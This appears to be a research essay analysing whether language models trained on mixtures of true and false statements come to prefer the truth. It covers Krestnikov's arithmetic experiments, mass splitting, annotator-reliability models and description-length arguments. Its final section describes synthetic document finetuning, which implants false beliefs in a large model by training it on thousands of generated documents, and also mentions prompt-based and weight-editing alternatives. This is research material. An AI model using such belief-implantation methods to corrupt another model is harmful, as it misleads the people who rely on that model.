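When models wrote their own solutions, those trained on random errors did better at every size than those trained on one wrong rule. At 86 million parameters, the overall gap was 17.3 points. Neither group ever solved multi-step arithmetic, which lowered both averages. The gap was widest on factoring (70.4% to 38.3%), followed by differentiation (79.5% to 56.5%) and equation solving (61.0% to 45.7%).

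Mass splitting can favour the correct answer in this test too, because that answer only has to be more probable than each single wrong one. Suppose two models can each work out the correct answer to 70% of the problems, and both copy the frequencies in their training text. On those problems, the model trained on random errors gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of 12 possible errors about 4%. It will usually write the correct answer, so it solves about 70% of all problems. The model trained on one wrong rule gives the correct answer and the single false answer 50% each. Small differences decide which one it writes, so it is right on about half of those problems, or 35% of the total. The gap of 35 points arises without either model having a preference for truth, and it is about twice the 17.3 points that Krestnikov found.

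Real models choose one token at a time, so the probabilities of wrong answers that begin with the same digit add together until the answers diverge. This can reduce the advantage of the correct answer, but the test still doesn't measure preference. The two differed clearly at 12 million parameters, where models wrote 46.7% correct answers after random errors and 31.7% after one wrong rule, with no overlap between seeds, although the aggregate share on the main corpus showed no preference for the truth.

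## Falsehoods produced by one fixed rule

Someone who knows the rule behind an error can reverse it. On yes/no questions, a source that is always wrong is therefore as informative as one that is always right, as long as the reader knows which it is. A source that is wrong half the time is uninformative, because its answers have no connection with the truth. Fixed-rule falsehoods thus preserve information that random ones destroy. But they can also be as common and orderly as the truth, and a reader may then be unable to tell which is which.

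### How much a consistent liar reveals

One bit is the information needed to settle a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a source answers such questions with an error rate of e, and its errors are independent, each answer carries

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The entropy H(e) measures the reader's uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong, given an error rate e. Each answer provides 1 − H(e) bits of information, which is 1 bit at an error rate of 0%, 0.53 bits at 10%, and none at 50%. Because H(e) equals H(1 − e), an answer also provides 0.53 bits at 90% and 1 bit at 100%.

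A theorem in MIT's *18.310 lecture notes* gives the same quantity as the capacity of a communication line that flips each bit with probability e. No code can reliably send more than this through the line, but good codes can get as close to it as the sender likes. A line that flips half the bits has a capacity of zero. Stanford's *Lecture 8* (2017) points out that the capacity isn't half a bit, even though half the bits arrive unchanged, because the receiver doesn't know which ones did and could do as well by tossing a coin.

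*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) draws the same distinction among people who label data, separating "spammers", who label at random, from "malicious" annotators, who reverse the labels. Each annotator's score is (α + β − 1)², where α is the proportion of true "yes" cases the annotator labels "yes" and β is the proportion of true "no" cases the annotator labels "no". An annotator who is always right and one who is always wrong both score 1. A spammer scores 0, as does someone who answers "yes" to everything. If 90% of the true answers are "yes", the person who always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time, but their answers give no information about any particular case.

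When a question has more than two possible answers, knowing that a source is wrong rules out only the answer it gave. Suppose a bridge could have opened in any of 100 years, all equally likely, so that identifying the right one takes log₂ 100, or 6.64, bits of information. A source that always names a random wrong year supplies only 0.015 bits. One that always names the year after the right one supplies all 6.64, because the reader can subtract a year. This works only if the rule keeps different answers distinct. If it rounded every year down to the decade, the reader couldn't recover the last digit.

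All of this assumes that the reader knows the rule. Suppose instead that a source is either always right or always wrong on yes/no questions, and the reader thinks both equally likely. To the reader, each answer is then as likely to be false as true, however many answers the source gives. But if the reader can check one answer elsewhere, they can work out the truth of all the others.

### Two rules in equal proportions

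Suppose a program writes half of the solutions in a corpus by rule T, which is true, and half by rule F, which is false. The solutions are unlabeled and share the same style. If F were true and T were the common mistake, a program that again wrote half of the solutions by each rule would produce the same corpus with the same probability, and only the experimenter's answer key would change.

Bayes' theorem shows what a learner can conclude:

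P(T is true | corpus) / P(F is true | corpus) = [P(corpus | T is true) / P(corpus | F is true)] × [P(T is true) / P(F is true)]

The first ratio on the right is 1, so the learner ends with the odds it started with. It can discover that the corpus contains two systems of answers, learn both, and predict what each would give for a new problem, but it can't learn from the corpus which system is true, however large the corpus is. With random falsehoods, by contrast, the truth is more common than any single false answer even when half of all statements are false.

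When the two rules appear in unequal proportions, models usually rank solutions that follow the more common rule higher. Krestnikov's smallest models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the wrong rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Each problem had only one false answer, so mass splitting cannot have affected these figures.

A learner could also start with odds other than 1. If it expected true rules to be consistent, it might reject a(b + c) = ab + c, because that rule's results contradict one another. But a false world that passes every cross-check would remove that clue too. Experiments would have to test whether training gives a language model any such expectation.

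### Comparing several sources

A reader who knows who made each statement can estimate how accurate the sources are from the pattern of agreement between them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in patient records, where clinicians may record different answers and the true one is unavailable. Their model gives each observer separate error rates and assumes that, given the true answer, observers make errors independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a simplification of reality that has still been widely used in crowdsourcing. Sources that copy one another's mistakes violate the independence assumption.

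Dawid and Skene fitted the model with the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm. A typical run starts with a guess at the true answers, such as a majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates by comparing their answers with that guess. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

It was unclear at first whether the estimates could be trusted, because nobody knew in 1979 whether the model was identifiable (*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, 2021). A model is identifiable if two different sets of error rates can never produce the same distribution of answers. Researchers later proved identifiability under certain conditions, first for special cases such as yes/no questions that every observer answers. For questions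 with more than two answers, some proofs use the answers of three observers at a time.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, give a short derivation for yes/no questions on which both answers are equally common. They define a source's reliability as

θ = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The agreement between two sources i and j is the fraction of questions on which they give the same answer minus the fraction on which they differ. If their errors are independent, it equals the product of their reliabilities:

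C(i, j) = θᵢ × θⱼ

Anyone with the answers can calculate the agreements without knowing the truth. With three sources, the reliabilities follow from

θₖ² = C(i, k) × C(j, k) / C(i, j)

because θᵢ and θⱼ cancel.

Suppose sources A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4. A and B give the same answer to 74% of questions and differ on 26%, an agreement of 0.48. The agreement is −0.32 between A and C and −0.24 between B and C. Someone who knows only these three numbers can calculate

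- θ² for A = (0.48 × −0.32) / −0.24 = 0.64, so θ is 0.8 or −0.8
- θ² for B = (0.48 × −0.24) / −0.32 = 0.36, so θ is 0.6 or −0.6
- θ² for C = (−0.32 × −0.24) / 0.48 = 0.16, so θ is 0.4 or −0.4

A and B agree more often than not, so their reliabilities have the same sign. C's reliability has the opposite sign, which leaves two solutions.

| Source | Accuracy, first solution | Accuracy, mirror solution |
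|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the mirror solution, every true answer is reversed, and each source's accuracy is 1 minus its accuracy in the first solution. The two solutions give the same probability to every combination of answers, not only to every pair. For example, both predict that all three sources will say "yes" to 11.5% of questions. Asking more questions would make the measured agreements more precise but could never show which solution is right.

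With only two sources, the agreement determines only the product of their reliabilities, so an agreement of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 0.98 and 0.75. With more possible answers, there are more solutions like the mirror solution, because any renaming of the answers fits equally well, and three answers can be renamed in six ways.

### Breaking the tie

The usual way to choose between the two solutions is to assume that most sources are better than chance, as Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) suggest in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. In the example, this assumption selects the first solution, because two of the three sources are better than chance there and only one is in the mirror solution. If the true accuracies had been 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the data would have been the same, and the assumption would have selected the wrong solution without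 any sign of the error.

Other assumptions can also break the tie. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists three common ones, which are that accuracy is at least 0.5 for every source, on average across sources, or for one particular source. The first rules out both solutions in the example, because each contains a source below 0.5. The third works if the trusted source is A or B, but selects the mirror solution if it is C.

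The assumption that the average accuracy is above 0.5 can also conflict with the assumption that most sources are better than chance. If the true accuracies are 0.95, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is above 0.5 but most of the sources are worse than chance. In the mirror solution, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.6, most of the sources are better than chance but the average is below 0.5. A reader would therefore choose the correct solution by relying on the average, but the mirror solution by relying on the majority.

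Bonald and Combes assume that the reliabilities add up to more than zero, which is a version of the average assumption. All else being equal, the number of questions needed to get the signs right grows as 1 over the square of this sum as the sum approaches zero. Similarly, the data needed to find a true answer among random errors grows as the error rate approaches one half.

Some methods build the assumption into their starting point. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) began its search by assuming that every annotator was almost always right. This kept the true labels from changing places and fit held-out data better than the best of 30 random starts. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar procedure for conflicting web sources. The procedure gives each source a starting weight, then alternates between estimating the truths and updating the weights.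 If the starting weights are equal and positive, the first step is a vote, which will usually favour the solution in which most sources are right.

Once the tie is broken, the unreliable source becomes useful. The best rule for combining the answers is a weighted vote, in which a source with accuracy p has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The weights for A, B and C are 2.20, 1.39 and −0.85, so a "no" from C counts as evidence for "yes". Raykar and Yu note that Dawid and Skene's method can reverse a malicious annotator's labels automatically. In the example, the weighted vote is right on 90.2% of questions, compared with 90% for A alone and 79.8% for a simple majority vote. If the signs of the weights were reversed, it would be right on only 9.8%.

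These assumptions cannot help in the special case of two equally common rules. We can treat each rule as a source and consider only questions where a learner must choose between the rules' two conflicting answers. One source is then always right and the other always wrong, so their reliabilities are 1 and −1. These sum to zero, the average accuracy is exactly 0.5, and neither kind of source is in the majority. The learner would need outside knowledge about one of the rules, or a reason to prefer one on its merits.

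### What trained models do with one wrong rule

Krestnikov's experiments test whether language models have such a reason. The table shows the average aggregate share of the correct solution when half of the training solutions followed one wrong rule for each type of problem. The null value is 50%. The equal-length columns correct for answer length.

| Parameters | Main corpus | Main corpus, equal length | Standard corpus | Standard corpus, equal length |
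|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 43.5% | 46.7% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| 12 million | 45.8% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| 26 million | 46.4% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| 86 million | 48.8% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 49.7% |

None of these averages shows a preference for the truth. On the main corpus, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution 59.0% against random errors but only 48.8% against one wrong rule. A model with an average near 50% may be undecided about each problem, or it may strongly favour the correct solution on half of them and the false one on the rest.

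The first version of the preprint treated scores below 50% as evidence that models favour the false rule. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim and now attributes the low scores to the false solutions being shorter.

Length probably explains only part of the shortfall, though. On the main corpus, matching lengths removes only about half of it. At 3.5 million parameters, the share is still 3.3 points below 50%, and the four seeds differ too little for chance to explain the gap.

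Weak arithmetic could account for most of what remains at that size. The smallest models scored 95.1% when Krestnikov trained them on correct solutions only and compared the correct answer with a single false one. A model with that level of skill and no preference would score about half that, 47.6%, close to the 46.7% in the table. On the standard corpus, the equal-length shares are all within a percentage point of 50%, which is further evidence against a general preference for the false rule.

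Larger models gave much the same result. In the runs on 500,000 texts, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters had average shares between 49.3% and 50.7% on new problems. The measure could detect a preference, since models of the same sizes scored above 54% when trained on random errors and at least 96.4% when trained only on correct solutions. A separate set of 418-million-parameter models, trained on a larger version of the standard corpus with 1.4 million problems, scored 49.7% against one wrong rule and 56.3% against random errors.

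In the 500,000-text runs, the share for the 86-million-parameter models was 52.4%, about a point above the 51.3% that Krestnikov gives as the highest score frequency copying could produce there. Krestnikov counts this as no preference. It might be a slight preference for the truth, but models of this size showed none on the other two corpora, and the larger models showed none either.

These results add to the symmetry argument because the false rules were worse mathematics than the true ones. In one experiment, Krestnikov used wrong rules that contradicted each other. Addition gave a result one too high and subtraction gave one two too low, so adding 3 to 5 and then subtracting 3 gave 4. A learner that favored consistent rules could have rejected these, but the smallest models ranked the correct solution first in only 49.0% of pairs. Detecting the contradiction requires comparing one calculation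 with another, which models of this size may be unable to do. However, models did assign more probability to correct answers than to those produced by a fixed rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution.

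## Does the simpler account win, or the more predictable one?

Krestnikov's models with 86 million parameters shifted probability from random errors to the correct answers, but generally did not shift it away from answers that followed one wrong rule. This might be because training favours the system of answers with the shorter description, and a rule is shorter than a list of random errors. Or training might favour answers that a model can predict from the question, however long the rule behind them. Experiments can separate the two explanations because a long rule can be easy to learn and a short one very hard.

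### Minimum description length

The explanation based on length comes from the minimum description length principle. According to this principle, the best account of some data D is the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data with its help. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 over and over, so a one-line program can print it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones. Anyone who knows this proportion can state the sequence in about 7,200 bits, because each digit carries only 0.72 bits of information.

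If the hypothesis assigns probabilities to data, the second term, the code length of the data, is −log₂ P(D | H). Language-model training minimises this quantity directly. The code length of the hypothesis is harder to define. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another, which makes the choice of hypothesis arbitrary unless something else fixes the code.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure how many bits it takes to describe a neural network, without listing its weights. They imagine a sender and a receiver who start with the same untrained network and the same questions. The sender transmits a block of answers, using the network's probabilities to shorten the message. Both then train their networks on those answers, so the next block usually takes fewer bits. The network's description length is the total number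 of bits sent, minus the number the same answers would have taken under the fully trained network. On two collections of small photographs, this length had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. But Yang, Shi and colleagues also note that researchers still disagree about whether large networks tend toward simple explanations at all.

### What a mixed corpus costs

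Krestnikov applies the principle to a corpus of n answers, some from a true system T and the rest from a false system F. A learner that wants to reproduce the corpus has to store both systems, a record of which one produced each answer, and whatever the systems leave open about the answers:

total cost = L(T) + L(F) + L(z₁, …, zₙ) + Σ L(aᵢ | zᵢ)

Here aᵢ is an answer and zᵢ identifies the system behind it. If the corpus uses several wrong rules, zᵢ also has to identify the rule.

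Suppose a corpus has 5,000 false answers, and that it takes 500 bits to state any one rule or the list of possible random errors.

| False side of the corpus | Stating the rules | Specifying the false answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong rule | 500 bits | 0 | 500 bits |
| Two wrong rules, chosen at random | 1,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 6,000 bits |
| Ten wrong rules, chosen at random | 5,000 bits | 16,610 bits | 21,610 bits |
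| Random errors, 12 possible per problem | 500 bits | 17,925 bits | 18,425 bits |

The true side takes 500 bits in every case. The table leaves out the record of which answers are true, because that record takes the same number of bits for every kind of falsehood.

Krestnikov drew three predictions from this framework:

- Against random errors, the correct answers should get more probability, because the false side costs far more to store.
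- Against one wrong rule, neither side should gain, because they cost about the same.
- Against several wrong rules chosen at random, the cost of recording the choices should restore the advantage of the correct answers.

The prediction for random errors held for the 86-million-parameter models on both corpora, but not for smaller models on the main corpus. The prediction for one wrong rule held with one exception. The prediction for several rules failed because the aggregate share was no higher with two rules than with one and fell to 38.7% with ten.

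The step from costs to probabilities is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of c and divides the remaining 1 − c among the false ones. If true and false answers are equally common, the average cost of recording which side an answer is on is

−½ log₂ c − ½ log₂(1 − c)

This is lowest at c = ½. Specifying a particular false answer takes additional bits, but their number doesn't depend on c, so an ideal compressor that knew which errors were possible would give each side half of the probability, even if the errors were random. Predicting a preference for the truth requires a further assumption, for example that real training leaves the side that takes more bits to encode partly unlearned. Krestnikov presents the derivation as motivation for the experiments, not as a theorem about how networks train.

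### One false rule with more constants

Adding more wrong rules also adds more possible false answers per problem, which is what misled the first version of the preprint. Krestnikov therefore designed a test with a single false rule that could be made longer. It replaces the product a × b with

a × b + T[|a| mod L]

where T is a fixed table of L constants. With L = 1, the rule always adds the same number. With L = 4, the remainder after dividing a by 4 determines which of four constants to add. For 7 × 6, the remainder is 3. If the table's entry for 3 is 5, the false product is 47.

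The tables had 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The size of the errors, the number of corrupted steps and the mix of problems stayed the same, and the average lengths of true and false solutions differed by at most 0.044 tokens. The results below are for models with 86 million parameters.

| Constants in the false rule | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate share (against every answer the table could give) | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
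| Share against the one false answer in the corpus | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |

The aggregate share didn't rise with the number of constants, although it should have if training penalised longer rules. The narrower measure did rise, but a model that hasn't learned the table can produce this rise without preferring the truth. With four constants, such a model might give the correct answer 50% of the time and each possible false answer 12.5%. The correct answer's share against the one false answer in the corpus is then 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%. The same reasoning gives almost 95% for the longest table, which has up to 18 different answers to a problem. The measured values are lower, which suggests that the models had partly learned the tables.

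The test is less damaging to the compression account than it may appear, because a learner has to pay for a rule only once. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the cost that a learner minimises as

cost of the model + N × excess cost per example

where N is the number of training examples. If a complex model takes k more bits to state than a simple one but saves d bits per example, it becomes the cheaper choice once N exceeds k/d. They tested this with pictures of handwritten digits, which the networks had to sort into small and large numbers. The colour of a digit was a simple but unreliable clue, and its shape was a more complex and more reliable one. Every picture also had a watermark from a set of patterns that could predict the answer well but took many bits to memorise. Marty and colleagues report that as the data increased,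 the networks switched between these features in the order that an optimal compressor would.

The same arithmetic predicts only a small penalty in Krestnikov's test. If each of the 64 constants has one of 18 values, the table takes at most about 267 bits. Spread over the roughly 1,340 training problems in the evaluation, that is 0.2 bits per false answer. Without the table, encoding each false answer would take up to 4.2 bits. An ideal compressor would therefore learn even the longest table, and its length would hardly matter. The results are evidence against a strong penalty for long rules, but the test could easily have missed a penalty as small as the theory implies.

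The rule with one constant is a puzzle for both explanations. It is short and completely predictable, yet the correct answer got more probability than the rule's answer at every model size. The correct answer's share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 63.0% at 12 million, 57.5% at 26 million and 55.6% at 86 million, and the confidence interval for every seed was above 50%. Mass splitting can't explain this, because each problem has only one false answer.

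Krestnikov notes that the rule corrupts only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the rest of the working correct, but has no tested explanation. Frequency might play a part. If false solutions contain correct multiplications in later steps, correct multiplication is more common than false multiplication in the corpus as a whole. A model that applied what it learned in one step to another would then tend to favor the correct method.

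### Making the false answer readable from the question

The selector experiment scores every model against the same kind of list of about 17.5 possible false answers per problem. Each false solution in the corpus uses one of these answers, and only the way the program picks it changes.

In the one-digit condition, the program reads the last digit of one number in the problem and looks up the constant for that digit in a table of ten. If the constant for 3 is 5, the false product is 5 too high in every problem with a 3 in that position. A model can learn this pattern from examples. The two-digit and three-digit conditions use the same table but add the last digits of two or three numbers to find the entry, which is harder to learn. In another condition, the program adds up all the numbers in the problem and uses the sum to pick from the whole list. This always gives the same false answer to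 the same problem, but no model learned it.

As in the other runs on 500,000 texts, Krestnikov scored the models on new problems and calculated the aggregate share only from solutions of equal length. The null value is between 50% and 51.3%. The table shows the results for models with 474 million parameters.

| How the program picks the false answer | Aggregate share | Share against the picked answer only |
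|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | not measured |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| From three digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| From two digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |

The last column shows how well the models learned each selector. A model that copies frequencies would score 50% if it could predict the false answer, about 91% if it had to guess among ten constants, and about 94% if it had to guess among the whole list. The models therefore learned much of the one-digit selector and very little of the others.

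The gap between the random and one-digit conditions appeared at every model size from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was between 43.1% and 44.7% with the one-digit selector, compared with at least 54.5% with random selection. Each condition had four seeds at the two smallest of these sizes and two seeds at the others.

A share of 43.4% doesn't mean that the models preferred the false answer. Calculated roughly from the equal-length scores, the correct answer got 43% of the probability on listed answers, the false answer picked by the selector got 24%, and the remaining third went to other false answers. The correct answer's lead over the picked one isn't evidence of a preference for the truth either, because a model that has only partly learned the selector divides the false side's probability among several answers.

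The low share could also come from uncertainty about the arithmetic, which lowers the aggregate share even in models that have never read a false answer. The random and one-digit corpora contained different problems, because drawing random errors changed the random numbers that the generator used for later problems. One group of models may therefore have learned multiplication better than the other. Krestnikov saved only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the models' weights, so the existing results can't show whether uncertainty explains the low share.

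The conditions also differ in the number of different false answers, which complicates the comparison. The three conditions that read one, two or three digits all use the same ten constants, while the random and sum conditions use the whole list. At 474 million parameters, the three-digit selector was about as unpredictable to the models as a random choice among ten constants, yet the correct answer's share stayed near 50% and did not reach 55%. Among the conditions with the same ten constants, making the selector harder to learn removed the deficit but did not produce a preference for the truth. The preprint doesn't include the natural comparison, a random choice from those ten constants.

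### How much of the compression account survives

In the condition that adds up all the numbers, the selector takes one line of code, so an ideal compressor could store the false answers in very little space. The models still could not predict them, and the correct answer's share was almost the same as with random errors. On this evidence, that share depends on whether a model can learn the pattern rather than on whether a short description of it exists.

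*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this difference. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. The paper shows that, to an observer with realistic limits on computation, the string is almost as unpredictable as coin tosses and contains almost no structure to learn. The proof is about cryptographic generators, whose output is far harder to predict than sums of digits. But it suggests a narrower compression account, in which a pattern shortens a description only if the learner has enough computation to find it. On that account, a learnable selector makes the false answers both shorter to describe and easier to predict, so the selector experiment can't show which of the two matters.

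Standard training can also miss a short solution that a network can represent. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that had to decide whether a binary string contains an odd or even number of ones. One that started from hand-built weights took about 870 bits to describe and was right on all the test strings outside the training range. Another started from random weights, with an objective that rewarded short descriptions. It also fitted the training data perfectly, but it took 2.8 million bits to describe and was right on only 60.4% of the same test strings. So when a prediction based on an ideal compressor fails, the cause may be the limits of training as much as a flaw in the account of what the data favour.

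Krestnikov didn't measure description length inside the models, but used gzip, a file-compression program, as a substitute to measure how well the true and false solutions compress as text. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher where the false solutions compressed worse than the true ones, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Four of these conditions had several wrong rules, so mass splitting had inflated their pair accuracy. When Krestnikov compared only those four and the matching one-rule condition, using the aggregate share instead of pair accuracy, the correlation was negative, though five points are too few to establish a reversal.

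The results support only one part of the compression account, the contrast between random errors and one wrong rule. They show no sign that the preference for the truth grows as the false system gets longer. Predictability explains more of the results, but it does not easily explain the test that varied the number of constants. The 86-million-parameter models learned the longer tables less well, which made the false answers harder to predict, but the correct answer's share did not rise.

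Krestnikov proposes repeating the selector experiment with the same problems in every corpus and a separate source of random numbers for the errors. The full probabilities would be saved this time. The repeat could show whether a learnable selector moves probability to the false answer or only makes the model less sure of the correct one.

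## A false world in which every fact agrees with every other

A coherent alternative world never contradicts itself, unlike a wrong rule such as Krestnikov's for expanding brackets. The work needed to build one depends on how many relations the corpus states. Whether its consistency affects a language model depends partly on which statements appear together in the training text.

### Counting the broken cross-checks

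In the road example, towns A, B, C and D lie at kilometres 0, 30, 50 and 90, and each group of three towns gives one cross-check. If a liar changes only the distance from A to C, from 50 to 70 km, two of the four checks fail, because 30 + 20 is not 70 and 70 + 40 is not 90. If the liar adds 10 km to every distance, all four fail. But if the liar moves C to kilometre 70 and recomputes its distances to B (40 km) and D (20 km), every check passes.

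The sentence "A to C is 70 km" is the same whether it is an isolated lie or part of a coherent false world, and only the other sentences about C differ.

The coherent lie requires changing at least three distances, not just one. Suppose the liar changes the distance between A and C but keeps the towns in order. For each other town, the liar must also change its distance to A or to C, or the distances among those three towns will no longer add up. Each of these changes is to a different distance, so with n towns the liar must change at least 1 + (n − 2) = n − 1 distances. Moving one town achieves this minimum, because it changes only that town's distances to the n − 1 others.

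| Towns | Distances | Cross-checks | Checks that one changed distance breaks | Distances a consistent liar must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 8 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 98 | 99 |

The same reasoning applies to any relation in which each statement follows from the others, because changing exactly one of them breaks the relation. A consistent liar therefore has to change a second statement in every relation that contains the first, then repeat this for each newly changed statement until no relation contains exactly one changed statement. Adding relations to a corpus can make this set of changes larger but never smaller. If the corpus also gives the driving time between each pair of towns at 80 km/h, the liar with four towns must change three driving times as well as three distances. In a corpus of unconnected facts, such as the fictional biographies,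 one change is enough.

A consistent lie can still affect only a small part of a well-connected corpus. Moving one town in four changes half the distances, but moving one in a hundred changes only 2% of them.

### When a contradiction affects prediction

A language model's training loss scores how well it predicts each token from the preceding text, without comparing documents. There is therefore no direct penalty if one document puts A and C 70 km apart while two others give 30 km from A to B and 20 km from B to C, and a model can learn all three figures. The sum affects the loss only where a text uses it, as in "B is 30 km from A, and C is another 20 km down the road, so A to C is 50 km." A model that predicts 70 instead of 50 in that sentence has a higher loss.

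Contradictions between documents could also matter indirectly. Storing the positions of 100 towns, measured from the first town, takes 99 numbers, while storing the distances between every pair takes 4,950. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the positions, and it would then have to store any distance that didn't fit them as a separate exception.

Krestnikov's smallest models showed no sign of gaining from consistency in this way. They scored only 49.0% against wrong rules for addition and subtraction that contradict each other. No solution in that corpus connects the two rules by stating that adding a number and then subtracting it should change nothing.

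In another experiment, Krestnikov added a check to each solution, so that the wrong rule's consequences appeared in the same text as the rule. One of the wrong rules computes a × b as a × (b − 1), which makes 7 × 6 equal 35. The check divides 35 by 6 and gets 5.83, which is 1.17 short of the original 7. For 8 × 5, the shortfall is 1.6. When a solution is correct, the same check returns the original number exactly.

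With these checks, pair accuracy was 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters, 64.2% at 12 million and 60.5% at 86 million. Models of the same sizes trained on one wrong rule without checks scored 47.2%, 49.6% and 51.4%. The result with checks at the largest size comes from only two seeds, and the decline with size may again come from the measure. The first version of the preprint breaks down the result for the smallest models by type of check.

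| Problem and check | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Do a chain of arithmetic, then undo each step | 95.8% |
| Factor an expression, then evaluate both forms at one number | 89.9% |
| Solve a linear equation, then substitute the answer | 88.2% |
| Solve a quadratic equation, then substitute the answers | 60.5% |
| Differentiate, then compare with the slope between two nearby points | 53.4% |
| Find a tangent line, then use it to predict a nearby value | 34.8% |

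The two weakest checks are approximate. A tangent line doesn't follow the curve exactly, so even a correct solution leaves a small discrepancy, which can hide the one that the wrong rule produces. A cross-check therefore helps only if the truth leaves a smaller discrepancy than the falsehood.

Krestnikov gives 50% as the null value for this experiment because each problem has one false solution. This holds only if the model can work out by how much a check will fail. If the model considers a failure as likely as a success, but considers ten amounts of failure equally likely, it gives the correct solution 50% and the actual false solution 5%. Pair accuracy is then 100% even though the model has no preference for the truth. This is mass splitting over answers that the model can't rule out, even though the corpus contains only one of them. Krestnikov didn't measure the aggregate share here,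 so this effect alone might explain the rise.

The checks also didn't lead the models to avoid the wrong rule in general. In the first version, the same models scored only 43.3% on ordinary problems without checks. When Krestnikov removed only the checks from the chained problems, the score was 44.3%.

An earlier experiment in the first version supports the same conclusion. Some false solutions were followed by an observation that contradicted them, such as a count of 50 items after a predicted total of 40. Adding such observations to up to half of the problems left pair accuracy at about 49% on test problems that had none. Krestnikov's explanation is that the wrong rule is always off by a regular amount, so a model can learn the discrepancy as one more pattern. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 48.2% when the false solutions explained away each discrepancy with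 a different excuse, such as that 5 is prime. In all of these experiments, the models may have learned what a failed check looks like without learning to avoid the rule that caused it.

Correct problems from other areas of mathematics had a less regular effect. When they made up 25% of the corpus, pair accuracy on differentiation rose from 35% to 56% in the smallest models, but it fell again when they made up 50%. Krestnikov suggests that the larger share diluted the effect.

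### Consistent falsehoods in ordinary language

The Wikipedia paragraphs in which each name has one fixed replacement come closer to a coherent false world in natural text. Models trained on an even mixture of original and renamed paragraphs ranked the original above the renamed version in 48.7% of pairs at the smallest model size and 45.9% at the largest. Mass splitting doesn't affect these figures, since each paragraph has only one false version. The models showed no preference for the truth, and the scores below 50% could come from differences in name length.

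These models may have known too little about real places for the false names to conflict with anything they had learned. On the 25 test paragraphs whose true and false versions had equal length, models trained only on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true name just 69% to 72% of the probability.

Krestnikov also invented a world with 50 entities, including minerals and potions, and 15 fixed rules about how they behave. The smallest models scored 46.6% when the false half of the corpus was consistent and 57.7% when it contained random errors. The first version took the 57.7% as a sign that the preference for truth carries over to natural language in a weaker form. Mass splitting makes that figure uninterpretable, because random errors give a question several possible false answers. The 46.6% is below its null value of 50% and, like the Wikipedia result, shows no preference for the truth.

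### Adding a false world to a model that knows the true one

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, so the corpus had to supply every relation. A model trained on ordinary text has already learned many facts that a new falsehood might contradict. Researchers can study this case with synthetic document finetuning. They describe a world in which one false claim is true, use a language model to write thousands of documents set in that world, and train an existing model further on them.

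Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in this way, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. They first wrote a description of each claim, several paragraphs long, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. In it they had to settle questions that the claim alone left open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the Earth's year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. This is close to moving a town and recomputing its distances, although nobody can recompute everything that a new law of gravity would change.

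A language model used each description to plan types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then to write and revise 40,000 documents, totalling about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a special tag before each synthetic document, because models trained without these precautions tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations.

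For comparison, they also tried two methods that need less compute. One was a persuasive system prompt, a set of instructions the model reads before a conversation. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes selected numbers inside the model to replace one association with another.

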